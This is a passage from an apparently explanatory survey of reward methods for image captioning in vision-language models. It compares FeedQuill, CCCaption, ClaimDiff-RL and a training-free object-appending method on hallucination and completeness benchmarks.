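| Number of claims only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Rewarding accuracy and quantity together raised the DeCapBench score by 10 to 12 points, while rewarding accuracy alone barely changed it and rewarding quantity alone sharply lowered it. DeCapBench suits the combined reward because it also gives credit for true claims that the human description lacks. If the human description has ten facts and a caption states four of them plus two other true ones, coverage is 6 out of 12 instead of 4 out of 10. But FeedQuill also did well on a test with no such link to its training, reducing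 the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a wrong object from 47.8% to 5.1%.

Ye and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on other groups' preference data. With the data from HA-DPO, POVID and CSR, its DeCapBench score fell slightly below that of the original model. With RLAIF-V's data, the score rose to 28.2, which was still below FeedQuill's, although the two methods scored almost the same on MMHal-Bench (2.59 for RLAIF-V and 2.60 for FeedQuill). They were thus about equally good at avoiding errors in answers, but FeedQuill produced more complete descriptions.

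Their comparison of data sources gives mixed support for on-policy data. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, reward models trained on other models' responses led to a DeCapBench score of 34.8, against 26.3 for those trained on its own responses. Its own responses led to the better MMHal-Bench score, 2.74 against 2.53. Using both sources gave the best score on each benchmark. Other models' responses are more varied, which may help a reward model recognize useful detail. Whichever source is used, PPO still trains the vision-language model on its own fresh samples.

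A reward can also measure completeness by testing what a reader could learn from the caption. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four vision-language models to write about ten questions for each of 44,000 images. A judge model then tries to answer the questions from the caption alone, and the completeness reward is the share it gets right. For the bicycle photo, one question might be "How many cars are parked?" The judge can't answer if the caption leaves out the car, and it answers wrongly if the caption mentions two cars, so this reward can catch the counting error that SCAPO reinforces. For the correctness reward, the caption is split into claims and a judge checks them against the image.

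Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B using GRPO, with a reward weighted 95% toward correctness and 5% toward completeness. Their ablation on OCRBench, whose images contain text, shows the trade-off between the two.

| Reward | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

The correctness reward alone raised correctness by about one point but lowered completeness by almost ten, as often happens when a model learns to say less. The completeness reward alone did not improve completeness on these images, although it did on charts, where the score rose from 71.0 to 74.6. The combined reward raised completeness from 50.1 to 52.8 but correctness only from 70.2 to 70.6, with each score averaged over nine datasets. One possible reason correctness rose so little is that the judge checking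 the claims was Qwen3-VL-2B itself, so it probably missed many of the errors that the model in training made.

### Counting omissions as errors

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) treats omitting a fact as the same kind of mistake as inventing one. Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference caption for each image, and the model being trained writes its own. Gemini then lists where the two captions differ, checks each difference against the image, and assigns any error to the caption that made it, which can be the reference.

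Each error has a weight of 1, 1.25 or 1.6 depending on its severity. If D is the number of differences, E the total weight of the model's errors and E′ that of the reference's errors, the reward is

R = 1/2 − 1/2 · (E − E′) / (1.6 · D),

with the fraction limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the reference for the bicycle photo is "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car". The caption with two cars and a dog differs from it on two points and is wrong on both. If both errors are severe, E is 3.2 and the reward is 0. "A man rides a bicycle" differs on one point, the missing car. If Gemini rates that omission as moderate, E is 1.25 and the reward is 0.11. A short caption thus scores little better than a wrong one. If Gemini finds no differences, the reward is a fixed neutral value, which stops vague captions from earning full marks. A further penalty applies to repeated hedges such as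 "possibly" or "might be".

The experiments used GRPO on 10,000 images to train a version of Qwen3-VL-32B already tuned on two million of Gemini's captions. In the comparison runs, Gemini gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. This quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when Gemini scored them without a reference. On CAPability, a public captioning benchmark, ClaimDiff-RL raised average F1 from 69.5 to 71.5, while single scores lowered it to 67.9 with a reference and 65.8 without one. F1 on the number of objects, which object-only labels don't help with, rose from 44.1 to 49.8 with ClaimDiff-RL and fell to 31.1 with single scores and no reference.

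The severity weights set how cautious the model becomes. The next results are average counts per caption on 160 images with human descriptions.

| Severity weights | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier penalties for severe errors led to fewer invented details but more omissions, so the method lets developers choose a balance between the two but does not remove the trade-off.

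Gemini both supplied the rewards and counted the errors in this table, which favors a model trained on its rewards. Human experts agreed with 87% of its individual judgments. When GPT-5.2 repeated the evaluation, its counts per image correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for hallucinations and only 0.33 for missing facts. Without the human description for comparison, Gemini found 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80 in the same captions. A completeness reward from a judge that sees only the image would therefore miss nearly half of the omissions.

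### Putting objects back without training

Lee proposes a method for restoring coverage in models that have already lost it. The method runs the trained and untrained models on each image and takes objects from the untrained model's caption.

1. List the kinds of object that only the untrained model's caption names.
2. For each, take the log-probability that the untrained model gave to the first token of its first mention.
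3. If it is above a threshold, append the sentence "There is also a [name of the object] in the image."

Suppose the trained model writes "A man rides a bicycle" and the untrained model writes the version with two cars and a dog. The cars and the dog are then candidates for appending. The threshold for CHAIR-DPO was a log-probability of −1.71, or a probability of about 18%. If the untrained model gave "cars" a probability of 60% and "dog" 10%, the method appends only the cars. Lee chose the thresholds on one set of 500 COCO photos so that coverage would match the untrained model's, then tested them on another 500.

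| Version | Coverage before | Coverage after | Wrong kinds of object before | Wrong kinds after | Appended objects that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.1% | – | 26.9% | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% | 79.2% | 8.4% | 21.6% | 44.8% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% | 79.5% | 7.6% | 25.0% | 41.4% |
| CSR | 64.7% | 79.7% | 12.2% | 25.8% | 44.6% |

Coverage returned to within a point of the untrained model's, but more than half of the appended objects were wrong. The restored captions were still slightly more accurate than the untrained model's, but only because the captions they extended were accurate. For CHAIR-DPO, the share of captions with a wrong object rose from 15.2% to 52.4%, compared with 55.2% for the untrained model. When the untrained model was stopped slightly early to match the restored captions' coverage, it did about as well as CHAIR-DPO and CSR. Only RLAIF-V kept a clear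 advantage over it, of 3.1 points.

A stricter threshold gave a better trade-off between coverage and accuracy. When the threshold was set to recover half of the lost coverage, RLAIF-V's captions reached 72.3% coverage, and 12.1% of the kinds of object they named were wrong, compared with 17.5% for the untrained model stopped at the same coverage. CHAIR-DPO also had a clear lead of 4.4 points at this threshold.

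The confidence score partly reflects the image. Appending candidates at random instead gave error rates 1.6 to 3.8 points higher, and the score lost nearly all of its ability to distinguish right from wrong objects when Lee swapped in an unrelated photo. But the method doesn't check candidates against the image, so it repeats the untrained model's confident mistakes. For one photo of a truck, the untrained model described a parking lot that was not there, and the method added the truck missing from the description along with a nonexistent car and fire hydrant.
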